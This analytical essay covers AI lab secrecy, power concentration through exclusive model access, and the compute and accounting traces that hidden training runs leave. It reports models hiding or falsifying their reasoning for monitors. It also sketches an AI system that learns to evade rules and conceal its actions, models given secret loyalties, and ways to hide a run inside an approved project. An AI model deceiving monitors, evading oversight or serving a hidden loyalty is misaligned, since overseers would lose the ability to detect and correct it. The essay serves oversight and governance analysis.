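Suppose 20 of the invented company's 1,130 single-project staff hold jobs like these and can in practice see everything. The expected leak rises only from 9.5% to 11%, so a lab that tracks only this average would barely notice the change. But the number of people who could leak every project triples, from 10 to 30, and the additional 20 are less famous than the executives and probably less well guarded. Clearing oversight officers for every project would have the same effect on both figures.

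These 20 people are unlikely to be a reliable check on the ten executives, although they know enough to notice a large project that nobody ever mentions. None of them has the job of working out what the company as a whole is doing, and most see only one side of it. The analyst knows how many chips a project uses but not what the model can do, and the administrator may be able to find the test results but has no reason to look. All of them ultimately report to the executives, who could take away their access.

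### How much employees already know

Real labs are less tightly divided than the invented company. Buck guesses in his post that a technical employee "probably closes more than half" of the gap between what a well-connected outside researcher like himself knows and what a lab's chief executive knows. He accepts that labs have some compartmentalization and that employees don't learn everything about their own company, but his estimate is still much higher than the one project in 12 that most people at the invented company can see.

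The difference is partly that Buck is counting information that would help someone make AI go well. He puts the most weight on how labs train their models to behave and what goes wrong in that training, followed by what new models can do. He also wants to know how the organization works and how trustworthy its people are. Much of this is common knowledge inside a company, whichever project a person works on.

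Suppose half of everything worth knowing at the invented company circulates freely among the staff, and the other half is divided among the 12 compartments. A random leaker then exposes about 55% of the total, which is close to Buck's figure, even though access to each compartment is as restricted as before. An employee can therefore know most of what the chief executive knows and still know almost nothing about 11 secret projects.

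Buck also thinks the total gap is fairly small at present. He would value an employee's access about as much as seeing all the public news and rumour on AI two and a half months early. Labs now tend to release models soon after finishing them, because competitors are close behind, and models with publicly available weights reveal much about how developers train them. The gap has been larger before. OpenAI finished the main training run for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work that led to o1 secret for ten months.

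These are one person's guesses. He says he isn't very sure of the result and would like someone to do a proper survey, though the AI company staff he has asked gave similar answers on the two and a half months. If he is roughly right, knowledge of what is going on at today's labs isn't limited to a handful of executives. But what employees don't know probably covers whatever the executives have tried hardest to protect, which may include the projects an overseer would most want to ask about.

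He expects the gap to shrink in the short term, as competition pushes labs to release models sooner, but thinks it might later become much larger. If one lab's AI systems speed up its research enough to put it well ahead, that lab will be under less pressure to release its best models, and there may be less gossip too. Its employees would then know far more than outsiders. Whether they would still know most of what their chief executive knows depends on how the lab uses compartments, and a lab with a large lead has more to protect.

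### How much executives know

The example may also overstate how much the executives know, since they can have access to a project without understanding it. If Chen spent a 40-hour week only reviewing OpenAI's 300 projects, he would have eight minutes for each. In practice, executives rely on what project teams tell them.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure, and its leaders' dependence on others for information, can make it hard for the people responsible for oversight to see how serious a problem is. Vaughan wrote a book about the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and later worked on the official investigation into the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. Damage to rubber seals called O-rings destroyed *Challenger*, and a foam strike destroyed *Columbia*. NASA had seen both problems on earlier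 flights, and nobody had hidden them.

In rough outline, NASA engineers who found damage after a flight examined it and judged it safe to fly again. They passed their evidence and conclusion up to the next level, which started its own assessment from both. The four levels of review were formal, adversarial and open to all. But the top administrators depended on the project groups for engineering information and analysis, so each review confirmed the original judgment. The next flight came back safely, which made the judgment look even better.

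NASA's safety staff were in no better position. They relied on the agency for money and authority and couldn't run their own tests. They generally heard about a problem only if engineers had already classed it as serious. An outside panel was more independent but inspected too rarely to make up for these limits.

Psych Safety, an online field guide that summarizes Vaughan's 1996 book on *Challenger*, says that the division of labour prevented anyone from assembling the whole picture. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's note on the same book, also mentions a tendency toward secrecy within NASA's silos, which may have made the problem worse.

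All this happened in reviews that were open to everyone. An AI lab with compartments would depend just as much on project teams and have fewer people in the room to question them. In the case of the three testers, each project might report to the executives that its model had passed, apart from one minor fault in the logs. The ten people allowed to connect the three faults would then have read three reassuring summaries, and might not connect them either.

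This is worse for safety than the original example, but it poses slightly less risk of concentrating power, because executives can't exploit a capability that they don't know their company has. That protection is limited because they can find out whenever they choose. A curious chief executive can ask to see the raw test results or demand a demonstration the same day, while the tester who first noticed the fault can't do the same for another project.

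More reports to the top would not necessarily help. After *Challenger*, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they were checking. *Columbia* was lost 17 years after *Challenger*, for organizational reasons that Vaughan found amazingly similar. If a chief executive tells the board that he didn't know about a dangerous project, he may well be telling the truth, and the directors would need a source other than him and the project team to find out.

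## Why exclusive knowledge of a lab's models can become power

Sometimes a chief executive knows exactly what a model can do when the board, most of the staff and the government don't. The power this gives him depends on whether he can also use the model and whether he can decide who else uses it.

### Knowledge, access and authority

Someone knows of a capability if they know a model can do something, such as break into well-defended computers. They have access if they can get the model to do it for them. They have authority if they can decide who else gets access, how many chips the model may use, and whether the lab tells anyone about the capability.

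A person can know what a model can do without being able to use it or decide who else can. In 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, was too dangerous to release to the public. It limited Mythos to its own staff, a small set of customers, and companies such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase that would use it to protect their systems. Anyone who followed the news could know roughly what Mythos could do, but far fewer people could use it, and Anthropic decided who they were.

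A safety tester typically has knowledge and access but little authority. A director shares formal authority over the whole company but may know nothing about a particular model. A thief with a stolen account has access until somebody notices. Access also varies in degree, because people can do far more with a model when they can run thousands of copies at once. Forethought therefore worries about a small group that has many more chips than anyone else, even if everyone can use the same model.

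### How a few people could get all three

Forethought's argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. When Forethought published the study in April 2025, AI models were far from this.

Seizing control of a country normally takes many people's cooperation. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a lab could probably run millions of copies of an AI system, or even billions, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. Whoever commanded those copies might need very few human helpers. If everyone had equally good AI, they could keep one another in check, so the danger comes from a few people having much better AI than everyone else.

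Exclusive knowledge of a lab's models could start with a sensible safety decision. In 2025, employees could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards, and the public got more restricted versions some months later. As models become more dangerous, a lab has good reason to withhold its best models from the public and eventually from most of its own staff.

The chief executive could exempt himself from these restrictions by arguing that the exemption would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal risk. A head of state could demand the same freedom in the name of national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either. Senior executives also influence who gets chips, so they could give their own projects more.

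While people do the research, many of them would know what the model can do, because they need it for their work. If AI takes over the research, the lab could withdraw their access, and they would lose most of that knowledge. The lab would also no longer depend on people who might refuse an instruction. A researcher can argue, delay, resign or report it, but an obedient AI system would carry it out.

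If only a handful of people have access to a lab's models, its leaders could understate what the models can do. Outsiders would have to rely on the leaders' account or on tests that the leaders arrange. Understating the models' abilities would be difficult if many people had access, since any of them could run the models and check.

| Step | What the leaders need | What others lose |
|---|---|---|
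| The lab restricts a dangerous model | Authority to set the rules | Access |
| Executives exempt themselves | Authority over the people who enforce the rules | A limit on the executives' own use |
| AI replaces the researchers | Authority to reorganize the work | Access, and then knowledge |
| Leaders understate the model's abilities | Knowledge that others lack, and control over who tests the model | A reason to intervene |
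| Leaders use the model to gain power | Access, with enough chips | The chance to respond in time |

Forethought describes several ways someone could turn exclusive knowledge of AI models into power. They might use AI to hack military robots or to design and build weapons in secret, though both would need technology that doesn't exist yet. Using AI for political advice would need much less new technology. A leader with far better strategic advice than his opponents could win elections, find legal loopholes and weaken the institutions that limit his power, and much of this would look like ordinary politics.

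Secret loyalties would make the problem last longer, because a model that secretly served one person could benefit that person even after the lab had given others access. The model might also pass the loyalty on to later models it helped build, including ones that governments use. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of skilled work. It expects this to become easier if AI does the work with little human oversight. Independent auditors might detect the loyalty, but they would need deep access to the model and its training data, and perhaps AI tools nearly as good as the lab's own.

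The evidence for these steps is uneven. Restricted access already exists, as Mythos shows. AI has also begun to take part in the research, with OpenAI saying that its latest models had meaningful design input from AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), though this is far from replacing the researchers. There is no public evidence that a lab's executives have given themselves a stronger model than their researchers can use. The argument is a forecast of what people with great authority could do if nobody prepares for it.

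### Months of secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, to be a closely guarded secret for some months. Only a few teams in an internal silo, the company's leadership and its security staff would know what the latest systems could do.

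Kokotajlo guessed that labs were already announcing new capabilities about three to nine months after first having them. OpenAI's delays with GPT-4 and o1 roughly fit this guess, but he expects labs to hide AGI for longer because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and perhaps a government order to stop.

Kokotajlo is at least as worried about mistakes as about a deliberate seizure of power. A few dozen people would have to find out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Kokotajlo expects equally important arguments about AGI, with more speculation and fewer calculations, and he thinks the group would most likely conclude that a dangerous system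 was safe.

Even if the system were safe, the same people would control it. They needn't have started with bad intentions. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who worry that, if they give up power, they'll be tried for reckless decisions they made earlier. In his scenario, they get excellent advice from their AI on how to avoid this.

The faster a lab is improving, the further ahead it can get in a few months. Better methods already make AI training roughly three times as efficient each year, and Stix and colleagues assume that an advanced AI researcher would raise this to nine times. Efficiency would then triple every six months, so the lab would make a normal year's progress in half the time.

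The same formula shows how much a delay would hide. If outsiders know only what a lab could do some months ago, its current methods are ahead of those by:

| Delay | At 3 times a year | At 9 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 3.0 times |
| 9 months | 2.3 times | 5.2 times |

At the faster rate, a lab that stays nine months ahead of public knowledge has methods about five times as efficient as the publicly known ones. Extra chips would add to this advantage. The ninefold figure is an assumption chosen for illustration, but with any acceleration, the same delay leaves the public unaware of more progress.

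Stix and colleagues think labs will have commercial reasons to keep their best systems for internal use. A company whose AI can do AI research may gain more from using it than from selling it, especially if each improvement helps produce the next. Since outsiders can't test an internal system, the company could accumulate economic and political power undetected, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. This could begin without anyone planning it, and by the time the company's leaders had to decide what to do with their advantage, few outsiders would know how large it was.

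The study also considers how AI systems themselves could gain power. In its example, a lab tells a system to improve AI research. The system does well, so the lab gives it more computing power and fewer checks. The system learns that evading the remaining rules helps it succeed, and it hides what it is doing. The executives still have formal authority over it, but they don't know what it is doing, and few researchers remain who could tell them.

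### Unreleased models in late 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on 24 November 2026, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had made public. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release these models. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

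The sources said researchers had found the models difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. They also said some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the humans monitoring them. If so, even the people with the most access may not fully know what the models can do.

In the statements that Mills quotes, Anthropic and OpenAI did not dispute the gap. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company is responsible for its own use of models. Anthropic also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security.

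"Far more powerful" is a judgment by anonymous employees, and outsiders can't measure it. A lab will also have a better model than the public almost any time it has finished one but not released it. But some of the evidence is public. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem over 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models were also responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

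OpenAI had published a different kind of evidence two days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, released internal measurements of how well its models predict text or code they haven't seen before. The measure is called log-perplexity, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026). Below 0.80, OpenAI saw large jumps in its models' performance in mathematics and cybersecurity, and at about 0.76 the models began to solve open mathematical problems consistently.

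These scores don't directly measure what a model can do. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A lab can therefore have access to a capability and full authority over it before anyone there knows it exists.

All this fits the early part of Forethought's argument, in which labs keep their strongest models from the public for safety reasons, but it fits the later part less well. If more than two dozen people could describe the unreleased models to a journalist, the knowledge had spread well beyond a few executives. The employees seem to lack authority rather than knowledge. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and those with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would put profits ahead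 of safety.

### Objections to telling more people

Rival labs and foreign spies may learn about a lab's models whatever the lab does to keep them secret. Kokotajlo accepts this and thinks it strengthens his case. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union. He expects China's government to find out about AGI even if the American public doesn't. A foreign spy agency that knows about a model doesn't constrain the lab's chief executive, because it has no reason to warn his board.

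A rival lab close behind is a better check, since it may soon have an equally strong model. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher if one project is far ahead, but thinks it remains serious even with several similar companies. The reports from late 2026 describe powerful unreleased models at two competing labs, which is mildly reassuring.

Disclosure might speed those rivals up. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for this reason. He thought it would start an intense race, won by someone who neglected safety or used AGI to take power. He no longer opposes it, because he now thinks the race is happening anyway and rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. He says he isn't confident about this.

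How much a disclosure helps competitors depends on what the lab discloses. A test score shows them how far behind they are, whereas a training method helps them catch up. Labs still typically treat figures like OpenAI's as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times. Pachocki admits that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the evaluation organization METR confirmed that the company had made a real sacrifice. OpenAI's decision shows that a lab can sometimes accept such a sacrifice, but a lab's leaders usually decide for themselves whether it is too great, and they may prefer secrecy for other reasons.

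Giving more people access to a model is riskier than telling more people about it. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and how their makers justify calling them safe, without letting terrorists get the weights. He also suggests that labs give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. If each of 10,000 researchers had a one in 10,000 chance of being a spy or having their account stolen by one, the chance of at least one such case would be about 63%. The spy could use the model under monitoring but couldn't copy it. That risk may be tolerable for a model that is good at mathematics but unacceptable for one that can design weapons.

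Forethought recommends different rules for different capabilities. It would share political and strategic skills widely, give hacking skills first to people who protect critical systems, and let employees and auditors use the best AI research tools. It would limit military capabilities to a small number of people, with oversight from several government bodies. It considers sole access by one person or group the worst arrangement. If nobody has access, the lab must be sure that nobody can get around the safeguards, because the first person to do so would have sole access.

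Telling the government might only move the power there. Kokotajlo thinks that even company leaders with terrible intentions would want the president on their side. If an employee later raised the alarm, a president who already knew about the project would be more likely to see them as a traitor than as a whistleblower. A commenter on his post argues that an honest briefing would also let the president take over the project, by nationalizing it or through quieter pressure. They doubt that going public would solve this, because humanity as a whole has no reliable way to decide what such an AI should do.

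This is a good objection to telling only the president. Forethought regards heads of state as a danger too, so it wants labs to inform the executive branch, the legislature (including several members of every major party), expert bodies, and a significant number of employees. These people have different interests, so if one abuses the information, another is likely to speak up. They don't all need access to the model to do this, but they need some way to verify what the lab tells them.

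### Separation of duties

Compartments divide knowledge among people, while separation of duties divides the power to act, so that no one can complete a sensitive task alone. In an accounts department, for example, one person enters a payment and a different person must approve it, although both may know everything about it.

Forethought wants labs to put different teams in charge of different stages of building a model, and to keep humans in control of those stages even when AI does the work. Several people would review all the code, and several might have to approve any use of a model without safeguards. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more approvals. The lab would compute a fingerprint of each finished model, a short code derived from its weights, and keep copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If someone later changed the weights, the model would no longer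 match the stored fingerprint.

Suppose a chief executive splits the work of building an unrestricted hacking model among three teams. If the lab only has compartments, none of the teams will know what the others are doing. Separation of duties would require people outside those teams to agree before he could start running the model, even if all three teams knew the whole plan.

The approvers have to know what they are approving, and they can't learn that from a codeword and a number of GPU-hours. A lab that wants this protection must therefore let more people see its secrets, which gives spies more people to target.

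The people who approve requests also have to be independent. Suppose three people must approve a request, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing to a dangerous one. If they decide independently, all three will agree only 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). If they all report to the person making the request and tend to give in together, the chance could be close to 20%, and the second and third approvals would add almost no protection.

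A chief executive might be able to abolish the arrangement, but would have to take power away from people who would notice and could object. Forethought also thinks that many people who might abuse such power are opportunists, who wouldn't spend years planning to get exclusive control of a model but might use it if they found they already had it.

Ordinary research is harder to control by requiring several approvals. Technical staff often give models short rounds of extra training, and any round could weaken a model's safeguards, even by accident. Requiring several approvals for every experiment would slow the lab down badly, but without any, one researcher could make an unrestricted model alone. Forethought has no complete solution and calls for more research.

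## The traces a hidden training project leaves in machines and accounts

An executive who avoids the approvals, or a researcher who never asks for them, still needs chips to train a model. Chips are expensive and scarce, so people track them, and a training project leaves records in several departments. Most of these departments keep the records for reasons unrelated to oversight.

### From budget to finished model

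The first record is usually a chip reservation. Labs commit to chips long before they use them, and Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Finance staff, capacity planners and the executives who divide the chips normally see these reservations. A reservation for a secret project looks much like one for expected growth, because it gives the number of chips and a date but not their purpose. Public filings can leave out the same information. In November 2026 Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in contractual obligations in its share sale documents, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, but that figure doesn't show what Anthropic will train.

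A program called a job scheduler decides which jobs run on which chips, and when. It logs who submitted each job, how many chips the job used and how long it ran. A lab can build its compute ledger from these logs. The engineers who run the cluster see the logs, and teams waiting for chips can often see at least the queue. In these records, a secret training job looks like an experiment, and researchers constantly start and abandon experiments, often under names that mean nothing to anyone else.

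Data-centre operators, who may work for a cloud company rather than the lab, monitor power and cooling. They can often tell a large training job from a public chatbot, because the chatbot's load rises and falls with its customers' day. But they can't tell which model is being trained, and AI agents doing research through the night might look like a training job to them.

Training also fills storage. Engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes two bytes, every copy of the weights fills two terabytes. Storage administrators see the size and owner of these files, but the files sit among backups and old checkpoints that nobody has deleted. If a project starts from an existing model, its files will probably be the same size as the original's and look like one more copy.

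Lawyers and purchasing staff see the contracts when a lab licenses text or hires experts to write training examples. Contracts for general text reveal little, since every model needs it. A contract for thousands of worked examples of breaking into power stations would reveal much more, although the lab might want them to train a defensive tool or to check that its public model refuses such requests. Labs also generate training data with their own models, and in those cases there is no contract to see. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study from the research organization Epoch AI, counts generating such data among the ordinary uses of research computing.

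The code repository records who changed which lines and who reviewed the change, and everyone with access to that part of the code can see this record. A new model design may need months of work by many engineers, but further training of an existing model may need only a new settings file and different data, so it looks like any other experiment.

Test results are the only records here that directly show what a model can do, and they exist only if someone tests it. Testers, safety staff and the project's own researchers normally see them. But a tester may receive a model with a label and no history, and could easily mistake it for an intermediate version of a model everyone knows about.

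The last record is the cloud invoice. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the companies that rent it to them have their own records of how much they used. Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence lab mostly rely on their parent companies' chips, so there may be no outside supplier with a separate record. Finance staff see the invoices, and sometimes outsiders do too. The journalist Ed Zitron published what he said were Anthropic's bills from Amazon's cloud service for 2024 and the first nine months of 2025. The 2025 bills came to $2.66 billion, or about $296 million a month, according to OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*. A monthly total like this combines research with the cost of serving customers, so a rise in chatbot use could be mistaken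 for a hidden training project.

### A run that fills the cluster

How noticeable these records are depends mostly on the size of the run. Take a lab with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, which makes 4 × 10^19 for the whole cluster. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model Grok 4. At this lab, a run of that size would take:

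5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 145 days

This is about 347 million GPU-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the range Denain and Wu assume, they would cost between $520 million and $1.04 billion. That is roughly $110 million to $220 million a month over the length of the run, or between a third and three quarters of Anthropic's average Amazon bill in Zitron's figures.

The run might well take longer, because the speed assumed here is high, at about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100 chip. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, on a version of the chip with slower memory and connections. At 25%, the run would last about 234 days.

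While the hidden run lasts, no other team has any chips. At the invented company with 12 projects, 11 teams would stop training models for nearly five months, and their managers would want to know why. The company couldn't use the cluster to serve customers either. Anthropic says its customers already want more computing than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware, so a hidden run of this size would reduce its sales as well as its research. A lab can buy short-term capacity to make up a shortfall, but Anthropic says this usually costs more per unit, and the purchase would produce another invoice.

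A slower run would still be conspicuous. Epoch AI finds that the time labs spend training their leading models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. Even spread over 270 days, this run would need about 54,000 of the lab's 100,000 chips.

The largest labs now have much more room for such a run. Epoch AI measures their computing in equivalents of the H100, roughly the chip assumed here. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 range from 615,000 at SpaceXAI, as xAI is now known, to about 1.74 million at OpenAI. A run on 100,000 chips would take about 16% of SpaceXAI's computing and 6% of OpenAI's. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for research and training in 2025, so the run would occupy about one in nine of its chips available for that work. Other teams could continue, but whoever allocates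 the chips would know that 100,000 of them had been assigned to something.

### A run that takes 1% of the cluster

Now suppose that someone takes a finished model and trains it further with 10^24 FLOP, perhaps to improve its hacking or to remove its safeguards. On 1,000 chips this takes:

10^24 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

The job uses 694,000 GPU-hours, one five-hundredth of the large run, and costs about $1 million to $2 million. A team that already has a few thousand chips could run it without a new reservation, leaving 99% of the cluster for everyone else.

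Further training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Chips do fewer useful FLOP per second in this kind of training because they spend much of their time generating the attempts. At 10% of the theoretical maximum, which is within the ranges Denain and Wu use for reinforcement learning, the same 10^24 FLOP would take about 4,000 chips for a month and cost $4 million to $8 million. Few people would question that use of the chips, since it is still only 4% of the cluster.

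| Record | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Further training with 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip reservation | Needs the whole cluster for months | Fits within one team's existing share |
| Job scheduler | Everyone else's jobs wait | One job among many |
| Power and cooling | About 155 megawatts, but a busy cluster draws that anyway | About 1.6 megawatts |
| Storage | Many checkpoints of a new model | Files that look like copies of an old one |
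| Data purchases | A vast general collection, perhaps reused from an earlier model | A small specialist set, or none |
| Code changes | Probably many, by many people | Possibly a few lines |
| Test results | Unusual if they show a large jump | Unusual only in the skill that the project trained |
| Cloud invoice | $110 million to $220 million a month | $1 million to $2 million in total |

The power figures rest on Epoch AI's data for OpenAI, which had about 0.6 gigawatts of power for the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. A power meter is most useful where chips are supposed to be idle, or at an undisclosed site. When a secret run replaces other work on a busy cluster, total power use barely changes.

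Small training runs can matter a great deal. In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 computing, Epoch AI guesses that the further training behind the o-series, which includes o1, took between 1% and 30% of the computing used to train the underlying model, which it presumes was GPT-4o or a smaller version. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the further training between 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI may therefore have produced o1, one of its most closely guarded projects, with a final round of training that took as little as about 10^23 FLOP. The experiments that led to o1 would have taken more, though OpenAI could have spread them over many separate jobs.

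Better models don't always take more computing to train than earlier ones. OpenAI has historically used about 100 times as much computing to train each whole-number generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Someone who checked only the largest entries in the company's compute records would have paid more attention to GPT-4.5 than to GPT-5.

### How much unlabelled work is normal

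Whether anyone notices a training run that uses 1% of a lab's chips also depends on what the other 99% are used for. Outsiders can estimate this by adding up what the lab spends on research computing and subtracting the cost of the final runs that directly produced its released models.

Epoch AI compared OpenAI's spending on research and development computing with the cost of training its released or announced models, using figures the company had shown to investors. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on computing to train models in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running them for users. It also recorded $1 billion for research computing, which was part of a larger cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it added $2 billion to the $3 billion for training, for a research and development total of $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs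 for models OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025 cost about $500 million. The other 90% went to experiments at various scales, generating data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing before selling shares in January 2026:

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
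|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The figure for MiniMax depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Leaving out Hailuo's final runs lowers the share to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ greatly in size and all spend most of the money on something other than final runs.

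Because labs generally pay for chips by the hour, these shares of spending are also rough shares of chip time. At the lab with 100,000 chips, if all of them do research and the split is the same as OpenAI's, about 90,000 on average are doing something other than a final run, and the small secret run takes 1,000 of those. Much of the rest also produces little, since Denain and Wu mention failed jobs, debugging and chips that sit idle between experiments. A ledger entry for 1,000 chips over a month with no published result is therefore weak evidence of a secret run. It would be stranger if the job's owner had recorded it as a failure on the first day and the chips had kept drawing full power for the next four weeks, but somebody would have to compare the scheduler's log with the power readings to notice.

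The 90% is hard to use for finding secret models because Epoch AI can subtract only the final runs it knows about. If OpenAI had secretly trained a large model in 2024, the cost would be included in the remaining $4.5 billion. The large run in the example would have taken 12% to 23% of that sum. Epoch AI can hardly rule this out, since its estimate for one public model could be off by as much as an entire secret model would cost. For GPT-4.5, it allows for 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour per chip. The total is about $130 million using the three low figures and about $1.2 billion using the three high ones.

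More recent figures are much larger but less detailed. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing for all purposes. Tom's Hardware estimates from the company's filing that at least $5.93 billion of this, about two thirds, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. In the filing, Anthropic says that all its work draws on one common pool of computing, but it doesn't explain how it divides that pool between research and customers. Spending on training a secret model would appear in the same total as spending on using it inside the company.

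OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Nobody has published how OpenAI divides this. If half goes to research and a tenth of that half to final runs, as in the earlier figures, about $22.5 billion goes to other research. The small run would be less than 0.01% of that, and even the large run would be under 5%.

All of this is a view from outside. A lab presumably knows what most of its jobs are for, but no lab has published what share of its research computing is labeled in a way that someone outside the team would understand. French-Owen's account of how Codex began suggests that a fair amount of that computing could be informal work.

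Even large changes to the schedule can have innocent causes. The security delay to Anthropic's recent model lasted more than a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In 30 days, the cluster in the example could complete about 100 runs of 10^24 FLOP. A lab that delayed a large run would naturally give the chips to other teams, so one would expect dozens of unplanned jobs to appear suddenly.

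### Hidden existence and hidden purpose

It is much harder to hide a project's existence from everyone outside it than to hide only its purpose or results. Colleagues can know that a project has 20,000 chips until March without knowing what it is for.

Compartments hide a project's purpose and results more than its existence and size. Reservations, scheduler logs, power readings, storage and invoices mainly show that a project exists and how big it is. Accountants and data-centre staff need that information to do their jobs, so even a very secretive lab has to let them keep it. Data contracts, code and test results show what a project is for and how well it worked, and a compartment normally closes these records to everyone outside it.

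Outsiders, too, can see the size of a project more easily than its purpose. Epoch AI estimated the size of GPT-4.5's cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, but OpenAI had already announced the model. The images alone wouldn't have shown whether the chips at the site were training a secret model, training a public one or answering customers' questions.

Results are probably the easiest to hide. A lab can tell its entire staff and the public that it is training a new model, while only a handful of testers learn how good the model is at breaking into computers. An auditor would find every machine and financial record complete and accurate.

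A run that fills most of a cluster is therefore very hard to hide from the people who operate the machines and pay for them, though they may know little about it beyond its size and codeword. A 1% run also appears in the logs, but it may go unnoticed because it is one of a great many jobs and no one has a reason to pick it out. Someone who had to match every job in the compute ledger to a registered model would have a reason to check it.

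### Cover from a legitimate project

Hiding one project inside another weakens nearly all of these records. Suppose a lab has openly approved a project to train a model that finds flaws in software so that defenders can fix them. The project has its own chips, specialist data, staff with permission to work on hacking, and regular tests of how well the model breaks into computer systems. Someone on the project then trains a second version, with no safeguards, for one executive's private use.

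People in an official project can use it as cover to train a second, hidden version of a model. The compute reservation and data contract are genuine, and the official purpose explains any alarmingly good score that a tester outside the project sees. The remaining traces are an extra job in the scheduler and an extra set of weights in storage. To recognize either as extra, someone reading the records would need to know how many versions the project was meant to produce. Usually only people inside the compartment know that, and some of them may have made the second version.

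A secret loyalty could leave even fewer traces. If someone changes what an approved run teaches the model without making the run longer, the run uses the same chips for the same number of days and costs the same. Scheduler logs, power readings and invoices would all match the plan. Only the training data, the code and perhaps the test results would differ. Even a perfect compute ledger would not reveal the change, so someone would have to examine the data and the model itself to find it.

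### What automated research changes

When AI does research, fewer people see the records. Kokotajlo makes a version of this point in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argues that AGI would let a lab do AI research with fewer people than Google needed for Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, its work on drone footage for the US military. Both projects became public after employees objected. Kokotajlo allows that secrecy would be difficult if the AI had to learn continuously from millions of conversations with customers, because the lab would then have to release the model to the public to train it. He doesn't expect this to be necessary.

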